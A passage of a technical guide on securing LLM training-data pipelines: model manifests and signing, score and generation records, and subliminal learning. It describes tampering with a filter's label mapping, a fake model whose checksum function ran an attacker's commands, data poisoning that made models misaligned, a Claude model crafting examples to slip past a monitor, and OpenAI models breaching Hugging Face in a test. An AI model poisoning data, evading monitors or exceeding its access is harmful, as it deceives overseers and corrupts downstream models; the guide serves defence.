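The pipeline asks the filter for the "keep" score and keeps a page if the score is at least 0.5. An intruder then edits the stored copy on the company's servers:

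```json
"id2label": {"0": "keep", "1": "drop"}
```

The weights calculate the same two numbers as before, but the names are now the wrong way round:

| Page | Output 0 | Output 1 | "Keep" score before | "Keep" score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to bicycle gears | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90, kept | 0.10, dropped |
| Spam page | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05, dropped | 0.95, kept |

If the filter used to keep 2 million of 10 million pages, it now keeps the other 8 million. Somebody would probably notice the share rising from 20% to 80%. But many pipelines rank pages and keep a fixed share. Such a pipeline would still keep 2 million pages, but they would be the worst 2 million.

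The digest of the weights is correct, and `config.json` is the same size because the two label names have the same length. The pinned commit does not reveal the change, since the file was changed after the download. The program above would stop with the message `Files differ from the manifest: ['config.json']`.

Some tools would miss this change. One command, whose source code is on the Rust documentation site docs.rs, compares a model with a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. According to its description, the command checks weight files, so a developer who uses a tool like this needs another check for the remaining files.

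The edit would not affect a pipeline that reads the outputs by position rather than by name. But Transformers' standard classification function returns the names from this file, and a developer may not know which method a library uses.

### Where the trusted digest comes from

Checking a file against a published digest is only as reliable as the published digest. If a website hosts both the file and its digest, an attacker who controls the site can replace both. The check will still detect a damaged download, but it won't detect that the attacker replaced the file.

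Most developers compute the digest themselves when they first download the model. Security engineers call this trust on first use. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, does the same with server keys. It records a server's key on the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. A manifest made from a first download shows whether the file has changed since then. If an attacker had already altered the file, the manifest would contain the digest of the altered version, and the original would fail the check.

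A digest from a second source reduces this risk, provided the attacker would have had to compromise both sources. The publisher may list digests in a paper or on a website that the hub does not control, or another team may have a copy of the same commit that it downloaded a year earlier. Comparing two downloads from one hub on the same afternoon adds very little. Popular models are easier to check this way, since many people have old copies of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, while a filter with 40 downloads may have no independent source for its digest.

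The program that checks the files must also come from outside the model's repository. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, which draws on an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The copy's loading script had a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, a name that might have reassured an engineer who skimmed the script. The function switched off a security check on web connections, then fetched and ran the attacker's commands.

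### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Developers who already had independent digests were in a better position when Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its internal systems on 16 July 2026. The company described its container images and published packages, which it builds and distributes itself, as "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that run on the hub), it said instead that it had found no evidence of tampering.

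The finding about models is weaker because it depends on how much the company searched and what its logs recorded. The disclosure does not describe comparing each model file with an earlier digest, which would have been a large undertaking with more than three million public model repositories.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later reported that the intruder had obtained write permissions, but that no unauthorized commit, workflow change, container image or package had shipped through its software supply chain. The article calls these "bounded findings", meaning that they apply only to what the company examined and do not show that the intruder was unable to make changes.

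There was no known motive to corrupt models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test, and that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. For the five days before the announcement, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, so a developer deciding whether to continue a scoring run had only the company's first statement to go on.

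A developer with a manifest from June could download each pinned commit again, compute the digests and compare them with the June values. For a dozen small filters, this takes minutes. The check would not depend on the hub's logs, and it would work even if an intruder had changed both a file and the hub's checksum for it. Running `hf cache verify` would be weaker evidence, since it gets the expected values from the hub.

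A team without a manifest could still have built one from its mirror or an old cache. As far as anyone has reported, these comparisons would all have matched. In this case, they would have let teams check quickly and independently whether their files had changed. No developer is known to have avoided a tampered model this way.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A manifest cannot help with a version that the developer has never seen before. A signature can, because the publisher makes it and the developer can check it at the first download. OpenSSF Model Signing is a format for this purpose from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out its parts, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through the process in more detail:

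1. The signing program computes a digest for every file of the model and lists the paths and digests in a manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto, which other security tools can read.
3. The publisher signs the statement with a private key. The program wraps the statement and the signature together in an envelope, so that they cannot become separated.
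4. The program adds what a user will need for verification, such as a public key or a certificate. The result is a Sigstore bundle, a single file that the publisher can distribute alongside the model. The model's own files do not change.
5. The user's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the signed manifest and checks the signature. It also checks that the signature came from the publisher the user expected.

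One signature covers the whole list. Red Hat points out that with a separate signature for each file, users could mix files from different versions. An attacker could then combine the weights of a filter's first version with the label mapping of its second, and every signature would still be valid. In Red Hat's demonstration of the combined signature, a signed copy of Granite, a small language model from IBM, passes verification but fails after `config.json` is deleted.

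#### Signing with a key or with an identity

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, or with a key whose certificate comes from the company's own certificate authority. Either way, the publisher must keep the private key secret for years, and users need a reliable way to get the matching public key or certificate.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with an identity. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, or the training system proves its identity automatically. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. A thief therefore has no permanent key to steal, but one who takes over the publisher's account can still sign models as the publisher.

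Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. The bundle includes proof of this entry, so users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. A company can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make, which would reveal a rogue insider releasing models as the company's own. Sigstore presents this as a way to stop such releases, but that depends on someone at the company watching the log and reacting.

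#### Verifying against an expected identity

The user names the identity when running the check:

```bash
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "EXPECTED_IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "EXPECTED_PROVIDER"
```

The exact form of the command has varied between releases, so a developer should consult the help text of the installed version.

Anyone with an account can produce a valid signature. In Red Hat's demonstration, the person running the commands signs IBM's model under their own identity, and an attacker could do the same with an altered filter. The check is useful only if the developer already knows which identity to expect. An identity copied from a README in the same repository has the same problem as the digest on the compromised website. It is better to get the identity from the publisher's official documentation and store it in the pipeline's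 code.

The developer has to solve this problem only once for each publisher, whereas every new version needs an independent digest. However, a signature does not fix the version, so an attacker could supply an older release with a known fault and its signature would still be valid. A pipeline therefore needs the pinned revision and its own manifest even for signed models.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including as an input to another model. It also notes that hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. A signature from the training system would let users check this, but one that an employee adds just before the upload would not reveal changes made between training and signing.

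### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalog, since March 2025. It describes itself as the first major model hub to offer this. Signed models have a badge on their catalog page, but the badge comes from the same website as the model, so a developer should still verify the signature.

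NVIDIA's instructions have a similar weakness. The user downloads the model and its signature from the catalog, then fetches the company's certificate from the catalog's server. An attacker who controlled that server could supply an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate, and the verification would succeed. A developer can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, comparing it with a copy from another source and keeping it with the pipeline's code. NVIDIA does recommend a separate digest check for the verification tool when users install it with pip, Python's package installer.

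There is little sign that publishers sign the filters in common use. NVIDIA's announcement covers its own catalog and does not mention its uploads to Hugging Face, where it also publishes a quality classifier. When version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025, Sigstore described it as ready for integration with the model hubs Hugging Face and Kaggle, but did not report that either had adopted it. A developer should assume that a filter such as the FineWeb-Edu classifier or lid.176.bin has no publisher's signature until they find one and verify it.

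A team can review an unsigned filter and add its own signature. The signature shows that the team approved the files, not who made them. This is useful in a large company, where one group reviews models and many others run them. Each worker needs only the reviewers' identity or public key to check the signature, and an intruder who can write to the model store cannot produce a valid signature for an altered copy. For a small team with one pipeline, a manifest in the code repository gives much the same protection with less work.

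### What passes every check

None of these checks catches a model that was already bad when the developer reviewed it or its publisher signed it. Even signing during training does not help against an "algorithm degradation" attack, because the fault is already in the weights.

A review can find some of these faults, but not reliably. If a filter gives the top score to any page with a certain rare phrase, a random sample of test pages will probably not contain the phrase, and reading the configuration and code will not reveal the fault either.

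Custom code can also change its behaviour while its files stay the same. SkillSafe notes that the script in the fake OpenAI model fetched its commands from an outside website, so the attacker could replace them at any time without touching the repository. Every digest would still have matched after such a change. Blocking internet access on the workers prevents this, and reading the code before approval should reveal that it contacts another site.

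Digests are also useful after somebody discovers a fault in a weight file. Names and commit identifiers can differ between copies of a repository, but identical files have the same SHA-256 digest. A developer can search every mirror, cache and manifest in the company for that digest and find each pipeline that used the bad file, even if someone had renamed it.

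## Recording which model scored each document

Searching for a faulty filter's digest finds the pipelines that used it, but not the documents it kept or discarded. The pipeline has to record which filter scored each document as it scores them, because a document's text doesn't show which filter passed it.

### The score record and the run record

Two tables are enough. The first holds one score record for each document that a filter scores. For the guide to bicycle gears, the record might be:

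| Field | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | 16 bytes | `5e0c91…b47d` |
| Raw score | 4 bytes | 3.375 |
| Run identifier | 4 bytes | 17 |

The second table holds one run record for each scoring run. Run 17 might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest digest | `a81f…03c2` | Identifies every file of the model, including the tokenizer and label names |
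| Code commit | `7d42…9be0` | Fixes how the pipeline prepares text and reads the model's outputs |
| Library versions | Digest of the lock file, which lists them | An update can change tokenization or default settings |
| Number format | bfloat16 | Rounding can move a page across the threshold |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100, batches of 256 | Processors add numbers in different orders, so the last digits vary |
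| Truncation length | First 512 tokens | Shows how much of each page affected the score |
| Threshold | Rounded score of 3 or more | Turns the score into a decision |
| Input | Digest of the list of input files | Shows which text the filter read, and at which stage of cleaning |
| Date | Start and end times | Allows comparison with the dates of an intrusion |

The manifest digest is the SHA-256 digest of the manifest file, so this one value covers every file of the model. The developer should keep the manifest too, because nobody can recover the list of files from the digest. Each worker should check its files against the manifest, then compute the digest from that same manifest. If it copies the value from a configuration file instead, the record shows only which model the developer meant to use.

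If any of these details changes partway through, the pipeline should start a new run, even for a small technical change. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, found negligible differences in quality when they ran their annotation model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. But an average can hide individual pages whose scores cross a threshold, and anyone who later compares old and new scores needs to know which differences to expect.

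Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, rank pages instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the decision about one page depends on all the others. These pipelines should store the cut-off scores they calculated for each topic.

### Raw scores and keep decisions

Storing each document's raw score takes more space than storing one bit for kept or dropped, but it lets a pipeline apply a new threshold without scoring everything again. Raw scores also make it easier to detect changes in a filter. If a new version scores every page 0.1 points higher, every raw score changes, but the kept-or-dropped bit changes only for pages that were just below the threshold.

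Hugging Face built the FineWeb-Edu dataset with its educational classifier and, according to its description of the dataset, removed pages that scored below 3. Yet the published rows include raw scores as low as 2.52. Each row also has a rounded score, and every rounded score is 3 or more, so Hugging Face evidently applied the threshold after rounding. Someone who applied a threshold of 3 to the raw scores would drop many pages that the original pipeline kept. The run record should therefore contain the complete filtering rule, including any rounding, and not just the threshold.

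The description also leaves out the number format the classifier used. The displayed raw scores between 2 and 4 are all multiples of 1/64, which is the spacing in that range of bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. A reader can guess that the classifier ran in bfloat16, but a guess is a poor basis for an investigation. The format matters because rounding to steps that large can put a page on either side of the cut-off if its exact score is within about a hundredth of a point of it.

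### Scores for discarded documents

Many pipelines save only the documents that pass the filter, so they discard the evidence of any good text it wrongly rejected. If a filter rejects 92% of its input, as FineWeb-Edu's did, a pipeline that stores scores only for the documents it keeps loses most of the scores.

Score records can also help developers find documents that the filter missed. In January 2025, Hugging Face released version 1.3.0 of FineWeb-Edu because the pipeline had failed to process some documents from nine of the web crawls. The correction added about 35 billion tokens. A dataset that contains only accepted pages doesn't show whether a missing page was rejected or never scored. With a record for every input document, a developer can count the pages without a score and find the gap on the same day.

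Other teams also ask for rejected pages. In the discussion *Do you have samples with scores in 0-1.5 range*, the Hugging Face user RASMUS asked for low-scoring examples to train a Finnish classifier. The reply pointed to the annotations behind the existing classifier, 70% of which are below 2. These suited the purpose, but they are the judge's ratings of a sample and do not show how the filter scored the pages it removed from the corpus.

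Pipeline tools make it easy to lose this information. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator can write the classifier's raw score, rounded score and label into separate fields, but its `filter_by` setting selects documents by label. A developer should leave that setting empty, save the scores of all documents and filter them in a separate step.

### New scores beside old ones

A new scoring run should add records without overwriting the old ones. Suppose a team scores documents to build a corpus in March, trains a model on it, and scores the same documents again in June. If the June scores replace the March scores, the team can no longer tell why a particular page was in the March corpus. It also can't compare the two runs page by page, which is the easiest way to notice that one of the filters behaves oddly.

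Each corpus build needs its own short record listing the identifiers of the scoring runs it used and any threshold that differs from the one in the run record. Otherwise, a developer who finds two scores for the same page won't know which one the build used.

### Identifiers that survive cleaning

The document identifier has to lead back to the same document years later. A digest of the text works well, because any team member can compute it from the text alone:

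```python
import hashlib
doc_id = hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).digest()[:16]
```

The code keeps the first 16 of the digest's 32 bytes. Among 10 billion documents, the chance that any two different texts share a 16-byte identifier by accident is below one in a billion billion. With 8 bytes, two or three pairs would probably collide. An attacker could deliberately create a collision at 16 bytes after around 2^64 attempts, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. They could then plant a harmless page and a harmful one that share a score record. Keeping all 32 bytes prevents this. Mixing a secret key into the calculation also prevents it, because outsiders then cannot test their attempts.

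But pipelines constantly change the text, which changes its digest. For the Dolma corpus, for example, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) removed about 70% of paragraphs as repeated headers, menus and the like, then deleted individual sentences that their toxicity classifiers scored above a threshold. A digest of the final text would depend on which version of the toxicity classifier had run, so replacing that classifier would break the link to every earlier score of an affected page.

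The pipeline should compute each document's identifier from its text once, right after extraction, and carry it as a field through every later step. If a step splits a long document, each part gets a new identifier and keeps its parent's. If the team extracts the page again with a better program, the text will differ and so will the identifier. A separate table with each document's web address, crawl date and archive location lets the team match the two versions. The table also records the different addresses of identical copies, which share one identifier and one score.

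### What the records cost to store

A score record takes 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 bytes, so the records for 10 billion documents take 240 GB before compression. If each record contained the 32-byte manifest digest instead of the 4-byte run identifier, it would take 52 bytes, and the total would be 520 GB.

Compression narrows that gap. A file of score records usually comes from a single run, so a repeated digest or run identifier compresses to almost nothing. The document identifiers are effectively random and do not compress, so either design needs at least 160 GB. A better reason to keep a separate run record is that a run has many other details, and copying them all into 10 billion rows would be impractical.

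Storing the text costs far more. The web pages in Dolma average about 2.6 kB each, going by the 9,812 GB that Soldaini and colleagues report for 3.7 billion pages. At that size, 10 billion pages take 26 TB. If a filter rejects 90% of them, the discarded text takes about 24 TB:

| What the developer keeps for 10 billion pages | Size before compression | Monthly cost at $25 per TB |
|---|---|---|
| Score records with a run identifier | 240 GB | $6 |
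| Score records with a repeated model digest | 520 GB | $13 |
| Text of the 9 billion discarded pages | 24 TB | $600 |
| Text of a random 1% of the discarded pages | 240 GB | $6 |

Recomputing lost scores also takes a lot of compute. Hugging Face used 6,000 H100 GPU hours to score the 15 trillion tokens from which it selected FineWeb-Edu. Annotating with a larger model takes longer. At the throughput Idahl and colleagues measured for their 4-billion-parameter model, annotating 10 billion documents would take roughly 100,000 H100 hours.

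Storage grows with the number of filters and documents. For the same 10 billion pages, a dozen filters would produce 2.9 TB of separate score records. Storing one row per page, with the page's identifier, 12 scores and 12 run identifiers, would reduce that to 1.1 TB. One score record for each of the 252.6 billion pages at the start of the Olmo 3 pipeline would take only about 6 TB.

Scores show that a filter rejected a page, but a person has to read the page to see whether the rejection was a mistake. For example, scores alone would not have revealed the discarded mathematics that Li and colleagues found. For public web pages, it may be enough to record the archive location, as FineWeb-Edu does in its rows, because the developer can fetch the page from Common Crawl again. Licensed or private text has no such backup, and an archive may later remove a page. Keeping all the scores and the text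 of a random 1% of rejected pages is a reasonable compromise for a team that cannot keep everything. A 1% sample is good for estimating how often a filter errs, though it will probably miss a fault that affects a few dozen pages.

### How public datasets record scores

Several public datasets already include scores so that other people can refilter the text in their own way. Refiltering requires a score and a way to match it to a document. Tracing a compromised filter also requires the exact model version, which none of the four designs below records.

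#### RedPajama-V2

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) took the approach furthest. RedPajama-V2 contains 113 billion web documents in five languages and takes up 270 TB. It includes text that other teams would have filtered out, along with 46 quality measures, so users can apply the rules of older datasets or invent new ones. Each measure is a list of entries with a start position, an end position and a score, so the same format works for a whole document or a single line.

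The quality files cover only the 32.8 billion documents that a small language model scored as most similar to Wikipedia. The other 80.5 billion have only the basic values in their own records, such as the scores from that model and the language classifier. The dataset covers five languages and omits pages that the classifier assigned to any other.

Most of the measures are simple counts, such as the number of words, which a user can recompute from the text alone, but the classifier scores also need the model that produced them. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), the announcement of the dataset, describes one of these scores as coming from the "same fasttext model" used in the previous RedPajama dataset. A user may be able to find a file that fits this description but has no digest to confirm that it is the right one.

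The identifiers also depend on model versions. The sample record in *RedPajama-Data-v2* has the identifier `2018-43/0000/en_head.json.gz/0`, which gives the document's position in a file. The "en" came from the language classifier and the "head" from the language model that measures similarity to Wikipedia. If a new version of either model sorted the page differently, its file and identifier would change. The document files include a digest of each text, from which users can build a more stable identifier.

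#### Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Dolma with a toolkit that stores scores separately from the text. Ai2's *Data Format* explains that the team expected to improve its toxicity classifier several times and did not want to make a new copy of the dataset each time. Text goes into a folder called `documents` and scores go into one called `attributes`, with a subfolder for each classifier. Corresponding files in the two folders cover the same documents in the same order. Each row of scores also repeats the document's identifier, so a program can detect when a file is off by one row and its scores would be attached to the wrong documents.

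This is close to the two-level design. Ai2 requires identifiers to stay the same across versions of a dataset and wants to be able to trace every document back to its source. The weak point is the classifier's name. The toolkit's scoring programs have names like `jigsaw_nsfw_document_v1`, and Ai2 describes some of the programs ending in `_v2` as faster implementations of the first version. The suffix therefore identifies a version of the code, and an engineer could replace the model file behind it without changing the name. The toolkit can also ignore existing results and run a classifier again, which apparently writes the new scores to the same place as the old ones unless the developer chooses a new experiment name.

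In TensorFlow's catalogue, the released version of Dolma has five fields for each document: identifier, text, source and two dates. Users of the corpus therefore cannot recover a document's scores or identify the model that produced them.

#### propella-1

Idahl and colleagues published annotations for three billion documents from existing datasets. Their model assigns values for 18 properties, such as reasoning depth, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. Each annotation includes the document's identifier from the original dataset instead of its text, so users can join the annotations to the documents. This saves space and avoids redistributing the text, but it depends on the original dataset's identifiers. If the dataset's owner changes the text under an existing identifier, the annotation no longer describes the current text.

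Every annotation came from the model propella-1-4b, but each record contains only the 18 values and the document identifier. It doesn't include a commit, digest, number format or hardware details. The team tested both 8-bit and 16-bit formats and ran one batch of about 500 million documents on 3,936 A100 processors.

Most of the properties are categories with a few permitted values, which makes them easy to use. For security, they have the same drawback as a keep decision, because a small shift in the model's behaviour may not change the category. The software also forces the model to produce a valid record every time, which prevents formatting errors but means a tampered model would produce valid records too. A developer building a similar system could store the model's probability for each chosen category as a raw score.

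#### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu stores each document's raw and rounded scores in the same row as its text, along with the page's Common Crawl identifier, its web address and a language score. Cleaning the text does not change the identifier, because it refers to the archived page rather than the extracted text.

The dataset's description links to the classifier by its repository name, and the rows do not show which commit of the classifier produced each score. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Hugging Face released four versions of the dataset and scored new crawls for at least two of them. The classifier's weights may well have stayed the same throughout, but a reader cannot verify this. Older versions of the dataset remain available as branches, so a developer who relies on the scores should pin a commit of the dataset as well.

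| Dataset | Document identifier | Scores for rejected documents | Can a reader recover the exact model version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | Position in a file | For part of the text | No, only a description of the classifier |
| Dolma | Stable identifier from the source | In the toolkit's files, but not in the release | No, only a program name and its version suffix |
| propella-1 | Taken from the original dataset | No, unless the original dataset kept them | No, only the model's name |
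| FineWeb-Edu | Common Crawl identifier | No | No, only the repository name |

The *HPLT3-Edu-scores* dataset has the layout closest to the score record. Its table lists each document's identifier, which is 32 hexadecimal characters (16 bytes), with three raw scores. Adding a run identifier to such a table would take 4 bytes a row and fix the main shortcoming of all these designs.

### Protecting the records

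An intruder who has replaced a filter has good reason to alter the records too. Changing the manifest digest in a single run record would attribute billions of scores to the wrong model. Deleting the score records would hide which documents the filter had processed. Publishers of public datasets have little need to guard against such tampering, but a developer who plans to use the records as evidence does.

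Banerjee and Aarne recommend several protections for training data that suit score records equally well. They include write-once storage, which does not allow anyone to change or delete a file after saving it, approval by more than one person for changes to a dataset, and regular recalculation of digests. They also recommend a log of every filter and transformation that a developer applies to the data, so that investigators can later work out where poisoned text came in. For score records, a developer could combine these measures as follows:

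1. Before a run starts, the pipeline creates the run record, and a second person approves it.
2. Workers save their scores as new files in write-once storage. Their accounts can create files but cannot change or delete them.
3. When a file is complete, the worker adds an entry to an append-only log with the file's SHA-256 digest, the number of rows and the run identifier. The run record gets an entry as well.
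4. Each log entry also contains the digest of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry therefore has to alter all the later ones.
5. Once a day, the system sends the latest digest to a computer that the pipeline's administrators cannot change. An intruder who rewrites the whole log cannot make it match the digests already there.
6. Once a month, a program recalculates the digests of all the files and compares them with the log.

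The overhead is small. If each file holds 10 million score records, 10 billion documents need 1,000 files of 240 MB each, and the log is less than a megabyte. Recalculating all the digests takes about four minutes of processor time at a gigabyte per second.

The 4-byte run identifier should be a simple counter. Deriving it from a digest of the run record would not reliably reveal changes to the record, because 4 bytes allow only 4.3 billion values, and an ordinary computer could find an altered record with the same identifier in minutes. Detecting such changes requires the full 32-byte digest in the log.

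These measures show whether somebody has changed a record since the pipeline wrote it, but not whether the record was correct at the time. An intruder who controls a worker can run one model and record the digest of another, and the log will preserve the false entry. Detecting that requires independently re-running the model on some of the documents.

If a filter is private, access to its score records should be about as restricted as access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a developer should keep its filters secret, because an attacker who knows how they work can write text that passes. A large table of documents and scores reveals nearly as much, since an attacker could use it to train a copy of the filter and test poisoned text against that copy in private. This risk hardly matters for a public filter such as FineWeb-Edu's.

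### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance supports keeping such records but is less detailed. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the US standards agency's general framework for secure software to AI. According to a summary of the document, *NIST SP 800-218A*, its largest addition is a practice called PW.3, under which developers confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model. Its tasks include analysing the data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering, which is a high priority, and tracking where the data came from, "when known".

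A developer could plausibly satisfy the second task with a list of web addresses and crawl dates. A score record also covers what happened to each page after collection. The words "when known" allow for old datasets whose history nobody can reconstruct, but a developer who runs the filter has all the details at the time and so has no excuse for omitting them.

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA and CISA and their partners issued joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage, among other techniques. For score records, these correspond to signing the run record, linking each score to its run, and using write-once files. The guidance is for any organization that builds or operates AI systems, so a developer still has to decide what provenance means for a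 page that has passed through a dozen filters.

### Objections

When a team discovers a bad filter after a model has finished training, new scores from a good filter do not by themselves show which documents the bad one let in. Without the original score records, the team would have to run the bad filter again on the same input, using the exact version and settings. The usual objection to keeping these records is the engineering time, more than the storage. Most of them will never be used in an investigation, and a team could simply score everything again with a good filter. This is a fair argument for a small corpus.

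Every team should therefore keep at least the run record. A small team can start with that record and put the run identifier in the name of each output file, which takes an afternoon. File names are enough until a later step shuffles documents from many files together, as most training pipelines do. After that, documents can be traced to their runs only if each one has the identifier attached.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the security measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this discourages companies from adopting them. An engineer who has to wait for approval before every experiment will look for a way around the system. If the pipeline writes the records automatically and a second person approves only the runs that feed a real training corpus, engineers can experiment freely on samples. A single approval can then cover billions of scores.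 Deleting records or shortening how long the system keeps them should always need a second person's approval, but this happens rarely.

Privacy is the most serious objection, because a developer who keeps discarded pages also keeps the personal information in them, including in pages that a filter rejected for containing it. Scores alone can be sensitive. Idahl and colleagues warn that their labels for unsafe content and personal information could help someone find such material. Removing the text does not make a record anonymous either, since anyone with a copy of a page can compute its digest and check whether it is in the table, unless the developer computed the digests with a secret key.

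Write-once storage makes deletion requests harder to fulfill, because it is designed to prevent deletion and a person may have a right to have their data deleted. The joint guidance of 2025 also covers secure deletion, according to CPO Magazine. One solution is to set different retention periods for the text and the scores. The text of rejected pages can expire after, say, a year, while the score records, which reveal much less, remain for as long as any model trained on the corpus is in use. If text must stay in write-once storage, the developer can encrypt each document with its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes the document unreadable even though the file remains.

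Stable identifiers also help with takedown requests. Ai2 lists this among its reasons for having them, because a blocklist of identifiers can keep a page out of every later version of a dataset. Without stable identifiers, a developer who deletes a page from one corpus may accidentally put it back in the next.

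## Recording the origin of synthetic text and of judgments from hosted models

A team that loses a filter's score can run the same filter on the same page again, but it cannot reliably recover a lost synthetic text by rerunning the generator. A generator usually picks each token partly at random, so a second run on the same page will normally produce different wording and perhaps different errors. The record for a generated text therefore has to cover everything that shaped that text.

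### What a generation record contains

Suppose a generator has rewritten the guide to bicycle gears as questions and answers, and one answer contains a false claim. The claim may have been on the original page. The prompt may have asked for a detail that the page lacked, or the generator may have invented it. A later cleaning step may have cut a sentence that qualified it. In each case a filter then accepted the result. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a record like this one:

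| Field | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text identifier | 16 bytes | `c41b70…9e07` |
| Source document | 16 bytes | `5e0c91…b47d` |
| Part of the source in the prompt | 8 bytes | Characters 0 to 6,200 |
| Generation run | 4 bytes | 52 |
| Random seed | 8 bytes | 7730418 |
| Rewriting run | 4 bytes | 53, which removed a stock opening line |
| Filter run | 4 bytes | 54 |
| Raw filter score | 4 bytes | 3.625 |

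Details that are the same for millions of texts belong in the run record, as they do for scores. For run 52, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Manifest digest `3be7…10fa`, and the name of its base model |
| Prompt template | Digest of the complete template, including the system prompt |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 1,024 tokens |
| Software | Code commit and digest of the lock file |
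| Retries | Up to two if the output has the wrong format |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes each request. Temperature controls how often the generator picks a less likely token, and a top-p of 0.95 limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together have a 95% probability. A change to any of these, even to one word of the prompt, should start a new run. The seed makes the random choices repeatable in principle, but small numerical differences between machines can still change a token, so the team has to keep the generated text as well.

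The record takes 64 bytes. For a dataset the size of Hugging Face's 486 billion rephrased tokens, with 500 tokens per text, the records would take about 62 GB, or roughly 3% of the space the text takes. Texts that the filter rejected should have records too, because a rising share of rejections may be the earliest sign that a new version of the generator writes worse text.

### Why reading the text is not enough

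Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample, and call this critical for preventing attacks through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a generator's trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on unrelated text that the generator wrote, such as lists of numbers. The effect is most consistent when the two models share a base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to be especially careful with text from the model they are training, and warn that a compromised generator could pass a hidden loyalty on to its successors. If the run record names each generator's base model, a developer can list all the text that came from models with the same base as the one in training.

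A human or machine reader is unlikely to spot such a trait in the text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They showed examples to GPT-5.4-mini and asked it to work out the system prompt over many rounds, but it did not name the animal in any of 20 attempts.

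The researchers' own method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt under which a model would be most likely to produce the data. It identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. In these experiments that model was the generator, so a team repeating the check needs to know exactly which generator wrote the text. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by altering the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, which is closer to the case of a malicious model file.

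These experiments also show why the record needs to include the system prompt. The trait came entirely from one instruction in that prompt. The generator's weights were unmodified, so its digest would have been correct.

It is uncertain how much subliminal learning matters for pretraining. In most experiments, researchers fine-tune a finished model by training only an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. It also faded when the system prompt during testing differed from the one during training. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts produced the effect without an adapter, by training only the part of the model that represents its input tokens. They also cite work in which traits passed between unrelated models when the generator had answered a broad range of requests,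 and a corpus of rephrased web pages is also broad. Neither study trained a model from scratch on such text, so the danger is better established for the later stages of training.

The sampling settings also matter. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected the strength of the effect much more than the seed used in training. A preference for cats passed on best at temperature 0, while a preference for eagles did so better at higher temperatures. Two batches from the same generator and prompt may therefore differ in their effect, and nobody could explain why without a record of the settings. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the trained model may pick up a related trait instead of the suspected one, so testing only for the suspected trait is not a complete check.

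A model can also transmit a trait by choosing among texts it did not write. Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated an attack of this kind on a public preference dataset, in which each entry pairs a better answer with a worse one. They used a small model to score about 740,000 pairs by how much a malicious system prompt increased its preference for the better answer, then kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the prompt. Yet five models trained on them, including four unrelated to the scoring model, became more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random selection. The attack used data for a late stage of training, and nobody is known to have tried it with a pretraining filter. If it worked there, the accepted pages would all be genuine, and only the score records would show which model had chosen them.

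Automated screening can also miss harmful examples. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model produce examples designed to misalign a small research model without setting off a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. It succeeded when given enough attempts. The test favoured the attacker, because Claude could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But if a pipeline screens a generator's output with a public filter, anyone who tampers with the generator can practise against that filter too.

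### How one judge affects billions of scores

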